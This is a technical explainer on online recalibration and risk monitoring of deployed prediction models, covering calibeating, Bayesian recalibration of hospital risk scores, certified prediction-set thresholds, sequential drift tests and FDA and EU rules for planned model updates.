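The running frequency matches the best constant, as the theorem guarantees, and halves the damage. A plain moving window does ten times better, although it has no such guarantee. The best constant, 0.82, is a poor standard here because it is wrong by eight points in each half of the stream. These errors cancel, so its calibration error over the whole stream would still be zero.

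The running frequency isn't calibrated either. In the second half its values stay between 0.82 and 0.90, while 74% of the pictures are labelled dogs, so its calibration error over the stream is about 0.055. Foster and Hart therefore add a randomised version that is calibrated as well.

Another option is to correct most of the error with a smooth map first. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) adjusts the intercept and slope of a Platt map after every outcome, then applies calibeating to the result. The two parameters can settle quickly, but no Platt map fits flipped labels exactly. Moving a calibrated 0.90 to the required 0.74 takes a slope of 0.48, while moving 0.99 to the required 0.79 takes a slope of 0.29. Calibeating's binned frequencies can correct the remaining error.

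### How many outcomes the guarantees need

Hu and colleagues define "recalibration" narrowly, as producing new probabilities with a calibration error of at most $\varepsilon$ and a loss at most $\varepsilon^2$ above the original model's. They prove that about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ steps are enough and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The method in *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability* (2023) needed $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps, and a method from 2017 needed $\varepsilon^{-8}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the three results give 1,000, 10,000 and 100 million steps, ignoring constants.

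The cube comes from multiplying the number of bins by the number of outcomes each bin needs. Forecasts spaced 0.1 apart fill about 10 bins, and each bin needs about 100 outcomes before chance alone stops producing gaps of about 0.1 between the forecast and the observed frequency, which makes about 1,000 outcomes in total. In the hard case that Hu and colleagues construct, the original model's forecasts are already the true probabilities, but they still take about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ steps to look calibrated.

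For an error of 0.1, the inequalities in the proof for the Brier score require roughly 250,000 steps, not the 1,000 that the rate gives without its constants. A hospital therefore couldn't use the rate as a sample size, although the proof wasn't written to make the constants small, and the method did much better than this on the photographs.

Hu and colleagues also settle a question that Chen and colleagues had left open. Running calibeating first, then applying the randomised recalibrator to its output, gives forecasts that are calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ and come within $\varepsilon^2$ of the refinement score, again after about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ steps (up to logarithmic factors). This holds if the model uses no more than about $1/\varepsilon$ different scores. Earlier methods needed about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps to do both.

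### Adapting to the amount of change

Methods built for a hostile opponent are cautious even when nothing changes. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, give methods whose calibration error shrinks when the data are more stable. They measure change in two ways. $W$ is the number of stretches within which the event rate stays constant, and $C$ adds up, over all steps, the distance between the current rate and the median rate. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the average calibration error is

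$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\left(\frac{C}{T^2}\right)^{1/3},\;\sqrt{\frac{W}{T}}\right\}.$$

The table applies this to 200,000 steps.

| Event rate | $W$ | $C$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 0.002 |
| One jump halfway, from 0.90 to 0.74 | 2 | 16,000 | 0.003 |
| Steady drift from 0.90 to 0.89 | 200,000 | 500 | 0.005 |
| Chosen by an opponent | up to 200,000 | up to order of $T$ | 0.017 |

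Counting stretches works best when the data jump once, and adding up distances works best when they drift slowly. The forecaster doesn't need to know either figure, because the method tests for change as it runs and raises its estimate when the test fails. One version also spaces its possible forecasts more closely near the rate seen so far than elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues forecast a single sequence without inputs, so their method doesn't apply directly to a classifier that gives different pictures different scores. They report that concurrent work extends the approach based on $W$ to forecasts with inputs. Their bound also covers only calibration, so the forecaster who always says 50% in alternating weather would satisfy it.

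### Results on the photographs

Hu and colleagues compared the unchanged network, calibeating, their own recalibrator, and the two methods in sequence. They also ran all four on CIFAR-100, replaying 10,000 test images from 100 classes for a million steps without changing any labels. In that test, each method corrected only the confidence in the network's top class.

| Method | Calibration error, cats and dogs | Calibration error, CIFAR-100 | Brier score, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
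|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.154 | 0.233 | 0.559 | 65.5% |
| Calibeating | 0.058 | 0.085 | 0.515 | 62.1% |
| Recalibration | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.553 | 64.4% |
| Both | 0.013 | 0.066 | 0.512 | 63.5% |

On the cats and dogs data, calibeating left an error of 0.058, close to the 0.055 calculated above for a running frequency that discounts old data slowly. Using both methods together gave the best Brier score. Recalibration alone improved the Brier score only slightly. Its guarantee gives no reason to expect more, since it only ensures that recalibration won't make the loss much worse.

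Accuracy on the cats and dogs was 78.6% with recalibration alone and 82.4% with recalibration and calibeating together. The unchanged network should average about 81.7%, since flipping a fifth of the labels in the second half lowers its accuracy there from 89.6% to about 73.8%. Recalibration alone therefore lowered accuracy by about three points, probably because it moved some probabilities across 0.50. Calibeating can also move a probability across 0.50, but it does so when most earlier pictures with that score had the other label.

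On CIFAR-100 all three corrections lowered accuracy, by 1.1 to 3.4 points, because of how Hu and colleagues turned a corrected confidence back into 100 probabilities. Suppose the top class has probability 0.50 and the runner-up 0.45. If the correction lowers the top class to 0.40, the other classes share 0.60 instead of 0.50, so the runner-up rises to 0.54 and becomes the predicted class. Someone who needs only a confidence could keep the original class and avoid losing accuracy. Hu and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover this experiment. The Brier scores in the table must be sums over all the classes, because a score for the top class alone couldn't exceed 0.33 at the calibration error shown.

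Both streams are easier than real ones. The same photographs come back in every pass, so without label flips the frequency for each score repeats exactly, whereas with 200,000 new photographs it would vary by chance. The labels also arrive immediately.

### A hospital model that may not do worse than the old one

A hospital has far fewer outcomes and is more concerned that updating might make a working model worse. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) address this concern with the guarantee in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction*. Their method, BLR, starts from a prior distribution centred on the current intercept and slope, updates it with Bayes' theorem after each outcome, and predicts by averaging over the parameters that remain plausible. It can also revise the model by adding patient variables, or combine the old model with one that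 is repeatedly refitted.

BLR assumes that one set of parameters is right for the whole period. A variant, MarBLR, assumes that the parameters have a small probability $u$ of moving by a random amount at each step. These assumptions affect the updates, but the guarantees hold even if the assumptions are false.

Feng and colleagues borrow two terms from hypothesis testing. Type I regret is the average increase in log loss compared with the unchanged model, counted as zero if the loss falls. Type II regret is the shortfall against the best sequence of updates in hindsight. Never updating gives a Type I regret of zero and no protection against drift. For BLR with $d$ parameters and $T$ patients, the Type I bound has the form

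$$\frac{d}{T}\log\left(1+\frac{T}{d}\right).$$

The table gives its value, leaving out constants. For scale, always predicting 50% has a log loss of 0.69.

| Patients | Intercept and slope | Intercept, slope and ten patient variables |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 500 | 0.022 | 0.090 |
| 5,000 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

MarBLR adds $d\,u\log(1+\delta^2T/d)$ to the bound, where $u$ is the assumed number of changes per patient and $\delta^2$ sets their assumed size. If $\delta^2$ is 1 and the assumed rate is one change in the whole period, the bound doubles. If the assumed rate is one change every 100 patients, the bound for 500 patients and two parameters rises from 0.022 to 0.13. Faster adaptation therefore weakens the guarantee, and adding patients doesn't remove this effect unless $u$ also falls.

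A narrower prior tightens the bound for either method because it keeps the parameters closer to the original ones. Feng and colleagues chose priors that limited Type I regret to 5% of the original model's loss, or 10% when they added ten patient variables. An exact calculation for MarBLR requires tracking $2^T$ possible histories of change, so the software approximates it. The software also sets the size of parameter changes differently from the version in the proofs, so the guarantee is less certain for the software than for that version.

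### Five hundred simulated patients

In the first simulation, 20% of patients belonged to group A and 80% to group B, and the relationship between predictors and outcome changed at different times in the two groups. The original model combined many decision trees. The table shows the estimated calibration index, another measure of calibration error, where 0 is ideal, averaged over 500 patients and 50 repetitions.

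| Method | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Log loss, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.371 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.580 |
| BLR, one map | 0.655 | 0.199 | 0.346 | 0.556 |
| MarBLR, one map | 0.590 | 0.176 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| BLR, map depends on group | 0.465 | 0.270 | 0.265 | 0.557 |
| MarBLR, map depends on group | 0.498 | 0.233 | 0.241 | 0.556 |

Both methods helped both groups. Letting the map depend on the group improved calibration for the smaller group and worsened it for the larger one, and the overall log loss barely changed. Refitting a single logistic map for both groups to all the outcomes so far gave a log loss of 0.558, so most of the gain came from updating the map at all rather than from the Bayesian modeling.

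When Feng and colleagues let the methods use ten patient variables, the AUROC rose from 0.767 to about 0.80 in the simulation with a single shift, and from 0.803 to 0.819 in the one where the original model decayed steadily. In a third simulation, they combined the original model with a refitted one and, after patient 100, deliberately made the refits worse by using only the latest 30 patients. Performance dropped immediately, then recovered as BLR and MarBLR gave the refitted model less weight.

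### Eight years of admissions

The case study replayed 108,002 hospital admissions at the University of California, San Francisco, from 2012 to 2020. The model predicted a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Feng and colleagues trained it on the first 2,500 admissions, which included 92 cases, and calibrated it on the next 1,000. About 4.1% of these 3,500 patients had the diagnosis, compared with 2.5% of the later ones, so the unchanged model came to overestimate the risk.

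| Method | AUROC | Calibration index | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.904 | 1.526 | 0.099 |
| BLR, recalibration | 0.906 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| MarBLR, recalibration | 0.907 | 0.450 | 0.079 |
| Refitted model alone | 0.924 | 0.657 | 0.078 |
| BLR, original and refitted models combined | 0.924 | 0.429 | 0.071 |

MarBLR recalibrated better than BLR, as expected when the diagnosis rate keeps falling. Its log loss was 20% lower than the unchanged model's, while the guarantee allowed it to be up to 5% higher. Adding age, smoking and a history of COPD to the map made almost no difference. Refitting improved the ranking, and combining the refitted model with the original improved calibration.

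A model trained on 92 cases is a weak baseline, and the study didn't compare the Bayesian methods with re-estimating the intercept once a year. The Covid and lung-transplant studies suggest that this would have achieved much of the gain from recalibration. BLR's advantage is that it comes with a guarantee in advance.

### Fifty patients inside the margin

That guarantee applies to the average loss over the whole period. If the unchanged model has a log loss of 0.58, a margin of 5% allows an average increase of 0.029 per patient, or 14.5 in total over 500 patients. An update could use all of that on 50 patients by giving each a risk of about 45% when the unchanged model gives the correct 10%, and it would still be within the margin if it matched the unchanged model on the other 450. If it did better than the unchanged model on those 450, its predictions for the 50 could be even worse.

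These might be 50 patients in a row. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can temporarily do worse than the original model, and in the first simulation calibration error spiked early on. A guarantee over eight years therefore doesn't justify trusting the update in its first week or skipping a separate approval for a risky revision.

The 50 patients could also be everyone in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients. Feng and colleagues say that protecting every group would require a separate copy of the method for each. But the bound rises from 0.022 for a copy that sees 500 patients to 0.13 for one that sees 50, so the guarantee is weakest for the smallest groups, which most need one.

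The theorems also assume that each outcome arrives before the next prediction. Outcomes for Northwell's Covid calculator took 28 days, and at the average rate about 1,000 patients arrived in that time. After a sudden change, no online method could have corrected the predictions for those patients. Feng and colleagues suggest waiting so that hospitals can correct missed diagnoses, which makes the labels more reliable but lengthens the delay.

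Regret can be misleading when doctors act on the score, even though the bound still holds, because regret compares the updated and unchanged scores on outcomes that the updated score helped to produce. In the earlier example of a hospital that treats anyone with a stated risk above 30%, naive updating led to 300 events per 1,000 patients instead of 200. An online update would have the same effect, with a score that stays near 30% and looks calibrated. The unchanged score of 40% has a higher loss on these records, so Type I regret is zero, although keeping that score would have prevented 100 events per 1,000 patients.

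## Thresholds certified on fixed data and then updated

A limit on regret restricts only how much worse an updated model can do than the unchanged one, so if the unchanged model gets worse, the updated one may too. Some users need an absolute limit on errors. Suppose a classifier gives each scan a list of possible diagnoses, and the hospital wants the correct one to be missing from at most 10% of lists. A single threshold determines how long the lists are. Two methods can choose that threshold from a fixed sample of labelled scans, with a provable statistical guarantee on the error rate: risk-controlling prediction sets, from *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), and Learn then Test, from *Learn then Test* (2021).

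Let $R(\lambda)$ be the risk at threshold $\lambda$, meaning the expected loss on a new case. Here the loss is 1 if the list omits the correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise, so the risk is the miss rate. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, give the certificate that both methods provide. For a chosen threshold $\hat\lambda$, a risk limit $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, it is essentially

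$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The failure probability is over random draws of the labelled sample. If it is 5% and the limit on the miss rate is 10%, at most one sample in 20 leads to a threshold with a miss rate above 10%. Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over such samples.

### Sixty-one misses in a thousand

The simplest way to get a certificate is Hoeffding's inequality. For a single threshold with an observed miss rate of $\hat R(\lambda)$ on $n$ scans, it gives

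$$R(\lambda) \le \hat R(\lambda) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

With 1,000 scans and a failure probability of 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a threshold passes the 10% limit if it misses at most 61 scans. Risk-controlling prediction sets start from the longest lists, shorten them step by step, and stop before the first threshold that fails. Trying many thresholds on the same scans does not raise the failure probability above 5%. Because a longer list never misses more than a shorter one, the method can choose a threshold with a true miss rate above 10% only if one particular threshold passes, the one whose true miss rate is exactly 10%.

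Learn then Test also works for losses that can both rise and fall as the threshold increases. It tests each candidate threshold separately and corrects for the number of tests. With 20 candidates and the simplest correction, each test gets a failure probability of 0.25%, and the number of misses allowed falls from 61 to 45.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so it is stricter than necessary for a simple count of misses. An exact binomial calculation would allow 84 misses instead of 61. With the limit at 61, a threshold with a true miss rate of 10% passes in only about one in 100,000 samples, far less often than the permitted 5%. This extra safety makes the hospital's lists longer.

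### A void certificate and a broken limit

The certificate assumes that future scans come from the same distribution as the sample. If the hospital buys a new scanner, that assumption fails and the certificate no longer applies, though the miss rate may still be below 10% and may even have fallen. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulate two overlapping classes and show that a change in class frequencies can raise or lower a classifier's error rate, depending on the frequencies it was built for.

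To prove that the limit is broken, the hospital needs labelled scans from the new scanner. Suppose it labels 1,000 of them and uses the same margin as before. With 61 misses or fewer it has a new certificate, and with 139 or more it has shown that the miss rate is above 10%. A count from 62 to 138 is inconclusive. Exact binomial limits narrow that range to 85 to 116.

### Choosing and checking on the same cases

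A certificate still holds after an update if the update changes no decisions and the data haven't shifted. Suppose a hospital flags patients with a predicted risk above 20%, and a recalibration halves the odds of every prediction, so that 20% becomes 11.1%. If the hospital lowers its threshold to 11.1%, it flags the same patients, and the certificate for the old rule covers the new one. If it keeps the threshold at 20%, it flags fewer patients, and the certificate no longer applies. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence, so there may be no threshold that reproduces the old decisions.

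The update is usually meant to change decisions. A team might take the latest 1,000 labelled scans, choose the threshold that misses exactly 100 of them, and report a miss rate of 10%. The true rate is above 10% about half the time, because the team used the same scans to choose the threshold and measure its miss rate.

Picking the best of several updates causes a similar error. Suppose a team compares 20 updated models, all with a true miss rate just above 10%, on the same sample. Each one passes an exact test about 5% of the time, so if their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Versions of the same model make similar mistakes, which lowers this figure, but the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

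The team can repair this by choosing the update on 500 scans and certifying it on the other 500. The margin then grows to 5.5 points, so the update can miss at most 22 of the 500 certification scans, or 4.4%. Alternatively, the team can use all 1,000 scans and correct for 20 candidates, as Learn then Test does, which allows a miss rate of 4.5%. The two limits are close here, but with more candidates the split allows a higher miss rate than the correction, because its margin doesn't depend on how many updates the team tried.

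### Twelve certificates a year

If the data keep changing, the hospital needs a fresh sample for each certificate. Certifying the threshold every month on 1,000 scans requires 12,000 labels a year. If the correct diagnosis takes a month to confirm, each certificate describes the previous month's patients.

Repetition also adds up the failure probabilities. If each certificate can fail with probability 5% and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of twelve fails can be as high as

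$$1 - 0.95^{12} = 0.46.$$

Without independence, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve guarantees fails could reach 60%. A hospital that wants to be 95% sure that all of them hold has to divide the 5% among the updates. It can give each of the twelve an equal share. If it doesn't know how many updates there will be, it needs shares that shrink fast enough to add up to 5% over an endless series. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare two ways of doing this, one that halves the share at each update and one that gives update $i$ a share of $6\delta/(\pi^2 i^2)$, where $\delta$ is the 5% total. The table shows how many misses in 1,000 scans each rule allows.

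| Update | No division | Twelve equal shares | Shares shrink with $1/i^2$ | Shares halve each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 61 | 47 | 58 | 57 |
| 12th | 61 | 47 | 34 | 24 |
| 60th | 61 | – | 23 | None possible |

If each update's share is half the previous one, the margin exceeds 10 percentage points from the 25th update on, so even a perfect result on 1,000 scans could not pass. Twelve equal monthly shares require fewer labels overall but run out after a year. Keeping the allowed miss rate at 6.1% with these equal shares would take about 1,830 labels a month instead of 1,000.

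### Old labels with new weights

A hospital with a new scanner and no new labels could try to reuse its old labels. Under covariate shift, it can multiply each loss by an importance weight, and the weighted average estimates the risk on the new scans. The hospital can certify a threshold this way if the weights are known and none exceeds some limit $U$. Each weighted loss then lies between 0 and $U$, so Hoeffding's margin becomes $U$ times as large.

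In the earlier image example, the weights were 0.6 and 3. With 1,000 labels, the margin grows from 3.9 points to 11.6, which exceeds the 10% limit, so no result could pass. Reducing the margin to 3.9 points again takes 9,000 labels. A bound that uses the variance of the weighted losses needs fewer labels, since few scans combine a miss with a high weight. But if the new scanner produces some kind of image that the old one never did, the weights have no upper limit and the bound guarantees nothing.

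If the weights were estimated, the certificate would also have to allow for their error. It would still depend on the covariate-shift assumption, which the hospital can't check without new labels. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, describe weighted versions of split conformal prediction that rest on the same assumption. These methods restore average coverage, which is a weaker guarantee than a certificate for the threshold in use.

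### Tests that allow a look at any time

To check a threshold repeatedly with ordinary tests, a hospital has to set a total allowed probability of a false alarm and divide it among the checks. Daily checks would use it up quickly. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recomputed a standard confidence bound as data arrived, without such a division, the share of runs with at least one false alarm soon passed the intended 10%, although each check met that level on its own.

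Their own method uses a lower bound $L_t$ on the current risk that holds at all times at once. They also compute an upper bound $U_0$ on the risk before deployment, and choose a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ for how much worse the model may get. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

If the two bounds fail with probability $\delta_T$ and $\delta_S$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$, no matter how often anyone checks. The method needs independent cases, true labels and a loss with a known maximum, but no assumption about the kind of shift.

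Timans and colleagues explain such tests as a series of bets against the claim that the risk is within its limit, $\varepsilon$. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. After each case with loss $z_t$, it multiplies its wealth by $1 + b\,(z_t - \varepsilon)$, where $b$ is the size of the bet. With a limit of 10% and a bet of 1, a miss multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and a hit multiplies it by 0.9. If the true miss rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the wealth does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, so the monitor can raise an alarm at that level.

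With a bet of 1, the wealth reaches 20 after about 68 cases if the true miss rate is 20%. If the rate is 12%, that bet is too large and the wealth tends to shrink, so the alarm may never sound. A bet of 0.22 makes the wealth grow at 12%, but reaching 20 takes about 1,400 cases. In practice, the monitor adjusts the bet based on past outcomes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves that, for a related method, the expected delay is shorter when the shift does more harm.

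These tests are slow to raise an alarm after a long good period. After 1,000 cases with a miss rate of 5%, the wealth in the example is so low that a miss rate of 20% takes about 1,600 further cases to trigger an alarm. The CUSUM chart avoids this because its statistic cannot fall below zero. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and acting on whichever one raises an alarm, but this weakens the guarantee. With a failure probability of 5%, a false alarm is certain to come eventually, and the average wait for one is guaranteed only to be at least 20 steps.

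Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried their test on a certified threshold. They built prediction sets for small photographs with a risk limit of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, using 1,000 images to choose the threshold and another 1,000 to bound the initial risk. They then added three levels of artificial fog and tested for a drop in coverage of more than five percentage points. All three levels void the certificate, but only the densest fog consistently caused a drop that large. With a stricter initial limit of 5%, the sets were larger and the fog did less harm.

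Conformal test martingales, an older kind of monitor, test for any departure from independent draws from one distribution. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, they behaved much the same under slow drift whether or not it was harmful, and they reliably detected only sharp changes.

An alarm shows that the old threshold has failed but doesn't supply a new one. Timans and colleagues run a separate test for every candidate threshold, so the hospital always has a list of those not yet rejected. It can't simply switch to one of them and keep the guarantee, because the 5% applies to each threshold over time and, as Timans and colleagues point out, doesn't cover one selected from the list along the way.

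The same mathematics can be used to decide when to update a model instead of when to raise an alarm. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) compares the old probabilities with a correction fixed in advance. For each outcome, it divides the probability the correction gave by the one the old model gave, then multiplies these ratios together. If the old probabilities are right, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A hospital could run a new recalibration map alongside the old one, without acting on its output, and adopt it once the product is large enough. A large product would show that the old probabilities are wrong, but not that the new ones keep the miss rate below 10%.

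### Monitoring with one label per step

Labels are often scarcer than cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds unlabelled cases to the test. A second model predicts their labels, and the few real labels are used to correct for its errors. Suppose the deployed model's error rate on the unlabelled cases is 8% when measured against predicted labels. On the labelled cases, it is 9% against predicted labels and 12% against real ones. The estimated error rate is then 8% + (12% − 9%) = 11%. The second model's errors cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if that model is poor, and a good second model makes it less noisy.

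In the main test, an image classifier received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step as noise gradually increased. In another test, a small language model answered questions that became harder at step 200. The table gives the step at which the average risk since the start crossed its limit and the approximate step of each alarm.

| Task | Limit crossed | Alarm, labels and guesses | Alarm, labels only |
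|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Harder questions | 280 | 500 | 530 |

The guesses saved about 40 labels on the images and 30 on the questions. That is a modest gain for 15 extra cases per step, and it depends on the second model. On the questions, the alarm came at about step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied the guesses and at about step 509 when a 3-billion-parameter model did. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is generous. A 5% limit would have delayed every alarm.

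Part of the delay comes from how the limit is defined, not from statistical uncertainty. The limit applies to the average risk since monitoring began, so the good results from the first 200 steps delayed the crossing on the questions by another 80 steps. The method also requires the labelled cases at each step to be a random sample of all cases. If staff label only the scans that look difficult, the correction is wrong.

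A monitor that uses no labels never raised an alarm on the images. It comes from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which extends this kind of monitoring to models that keep adapting after deployment. Without labels, its guarantee depends on hard-to-check assumptions about the model's errors.

### A wrong level or a wrong slope

A team can't tell from a single alarm about risk whether a new intercept would be enough. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates changes in the intercept from changes in the slope for models that predict which mortgages borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance and every prediction is too low, so the model needs a new intercept. If the scores have become less closely related to early repayment, the slope has changed and somebody should review the model.

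Xu tests the slope by looking only at which loans were repaid early each month, given how many were. Suppose a model gives two loans probabilities of early repayment of 2% and 1%, and exactly one is repaid early. The probability that it was the first loan is 67% if the slope is 1 and 59% if the slope is 0.5. A refinancing wave that doubles every borrower's odds of repaying early changes neither figure, because the intercept cancels out. Xu multiplies the evidence from each month into a sequential test of the slope, and uses the monthly counts to test the level separately.

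Xu monitored two models from January 2016 to August 2025, each on 20,000 loans a month. One was retrained every January and the other stayed as it was in 2015. The level alarm went off for both in January 2018. A test for a slope below a fixed limit never raised an alarm for either. A more sensitive test for any change in the slope detected a fall for the frozen model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained one in August 2019.

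That rule's proof guarantees only an average of 20 months before a false alarm, so it does little to rule one out over 116 months. But in Xu's simulations on the same loans with a constant slope, false alarms occurred in only about 2% of runs for the frozen model and 3% to 4% for the retrained model. Xu also compared a sequential method with one common way of dividing an error budget. After 240 monthly checks in simulations, the sequential method's intervals for the slope were 27% to 34% narrower.

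### Restarting after detected drift

A team that detects drift can discard the old calibration data and start again. Liang and colleagues do this for prediction intervals with a method called DriftOCP. It keeps a fixed threshold $q$ for a while and compares actual coverage with the target. If $s_l$ is the score of case $l$, it computes

$$Z_{j,t} = \frac{\left|\sum_{l=j}^{t}\big(\mathbf 1\{s_l \le q\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\right|}{\sqrt{t-j+1}}$$

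for every possible starting point $j$ since it last set the threshold, and restarts if any of these values is above a limit. Trying every starting point matters because a period of excess coverage can otherwise hide a later shortfall.

Liang and colleagues also use a stricter measure of success than long-run coverage. They add up the gap between actual and target coverage at every step, so a method that alternates between infinite and empty intervals scores badly. If the data change abruptly $N$ times in $T$ steps, the total gap grows at most like $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, apart from constants and logarithms, and they prove that no method of this kind can do better. Ignoring those factors, two changes in 10,000 steps give an average gap of 1.7 percentage points. The proof assumes independent cases, so it does not apply to many forecasts.

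The test of DriftOCP used 10,000 simulated cases and a coverage target of 90%. A fixed random forest, trained on 500 cases, made the predictions. In one setting, the standard deviation of the noise jumped from 0.5 to 2 at step 4,000 and to 3.5 at step 7,000. DriftOCP adjusted quickly after both jumps and was stable in between. Adaptive conformal inference adjusted slowly with a small step size, while a large one made its threshold fluctuate even when the noise level was constant. Across four settings, DriftOCP did about as well as adaptive conformal inference with the best step size for each setting, which a user couldn't have known in advance.

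This experiment used a restart limit of 4. If the forest made no errors of its own, the first jump would cut coverage from 90% to about 32%, and the alarm would come after about 48 outcomes. But a drop from 90% to 78%, as in the earlier example where errors grow by half, would take more than 1,100 outcomes to detect. A limit of 4 is about 13 standard errors, so it seems the limit could be lowered.

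The theorem, however, requires much higher limits. By the formula in the proof, the limit is already about 74 when the experiment's longest round begins, and the method could not have restarted in 10,000 steps even if every outcome had fallen outside its interval. The experiment therefore supports a practical version of the method that the theorem doesn't cover.

Restarting also leaves few cases for setting a new threshold. After a restart, DriftOCP keeps the old threshold for three more cases, sets a new one from those three, and sets later ones from 9 cases, then 27, and so on. A threshold set at the largest of three scores covers only 75% of new cases on average. A new certificate requires even more cases. Even with no misses, showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 10% takes 150 labelled cases by Hoeffding's inequality, or 29 by an exact calculation.

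### Change plans for medical devices

Regulators face a similar problem when they approve a medical device based on evidence from one version and the manufacturer then changes it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

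The guidance for devices that use AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans applies to all three main routes to the US market (510(k), De Novo and premarket approval). The FDA first finalised it in December 2024, replacing an April 2023 draft (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024). The August 2025 edition is also final. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities.

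The FDA's summary of the guidance doesn't mention recalibration, but a recalibration rule seems well suited to such a plan because a manufacturer can specify it fully in advance. The plan could limit changes to an intercept and a slope, and require the latest 2,000 patients with complete outcomes for fitting and another 1,000 for checking. It could also set the miss rate at which the manufacturer must withdraw the update. The impact assessment would need to cover patients whose treatment changes when their risk crosses a threshold, and smaller groups for whom a new intercept makes the probabilities worse. The FDA might not accept a given rule. Some changes still need a new submission, and the guidance explains when (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

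Accepting a plan doesn't make its checks statistically valid. A plan that allows each monthly update a 5% chance of failure would still leave up to a 46% chance of at least one failure a year. Sequential tests could help, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that nobody has yet used them to judge whether the evidence behind a system's governance is sufficient.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a comparable rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system doesn't count as a substantial modification, and so doesn't require a new assessment, if the provider determined it at the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A recalibration rule written down at that stage appears to fit this wording.

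### How acceptable updates add up

A device can get steadily worse even if every update passes its check. Suppose a plan allows any update that lowers sensitivity by at most one percentage point from the previous version. A device that starts at 90% sensitivity could be down to 80% after ten allowed updates. Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep when it occurs in trials that compare each new drug with the last one approved.

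Comparing every update with the original device prevents this gradual decline, but testing errors can still accumulate. If a manufacturer proposes a slightly harmful update every month for five years and each has a 5% chance of passing, about three of the 60 will pass.

Feng's earlier paper, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), simulated several approval policies. In the simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that didn't control the overall error rate. Two policies that did control it limited bio-creep and still approved most of the beneficial updates.

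The follow-up *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these protections assume the data come from one distribution throughout. But manufacturers need to recalibrate mostly because the data have changed. Suppose the original device's miss rate rises from 7% to 15% as new kinds of patients arrive, and an update with a miss rate of 14% does better than the original and every version since. The update would pass any comparison between versions but exceed a 10% limit on the miss rate.
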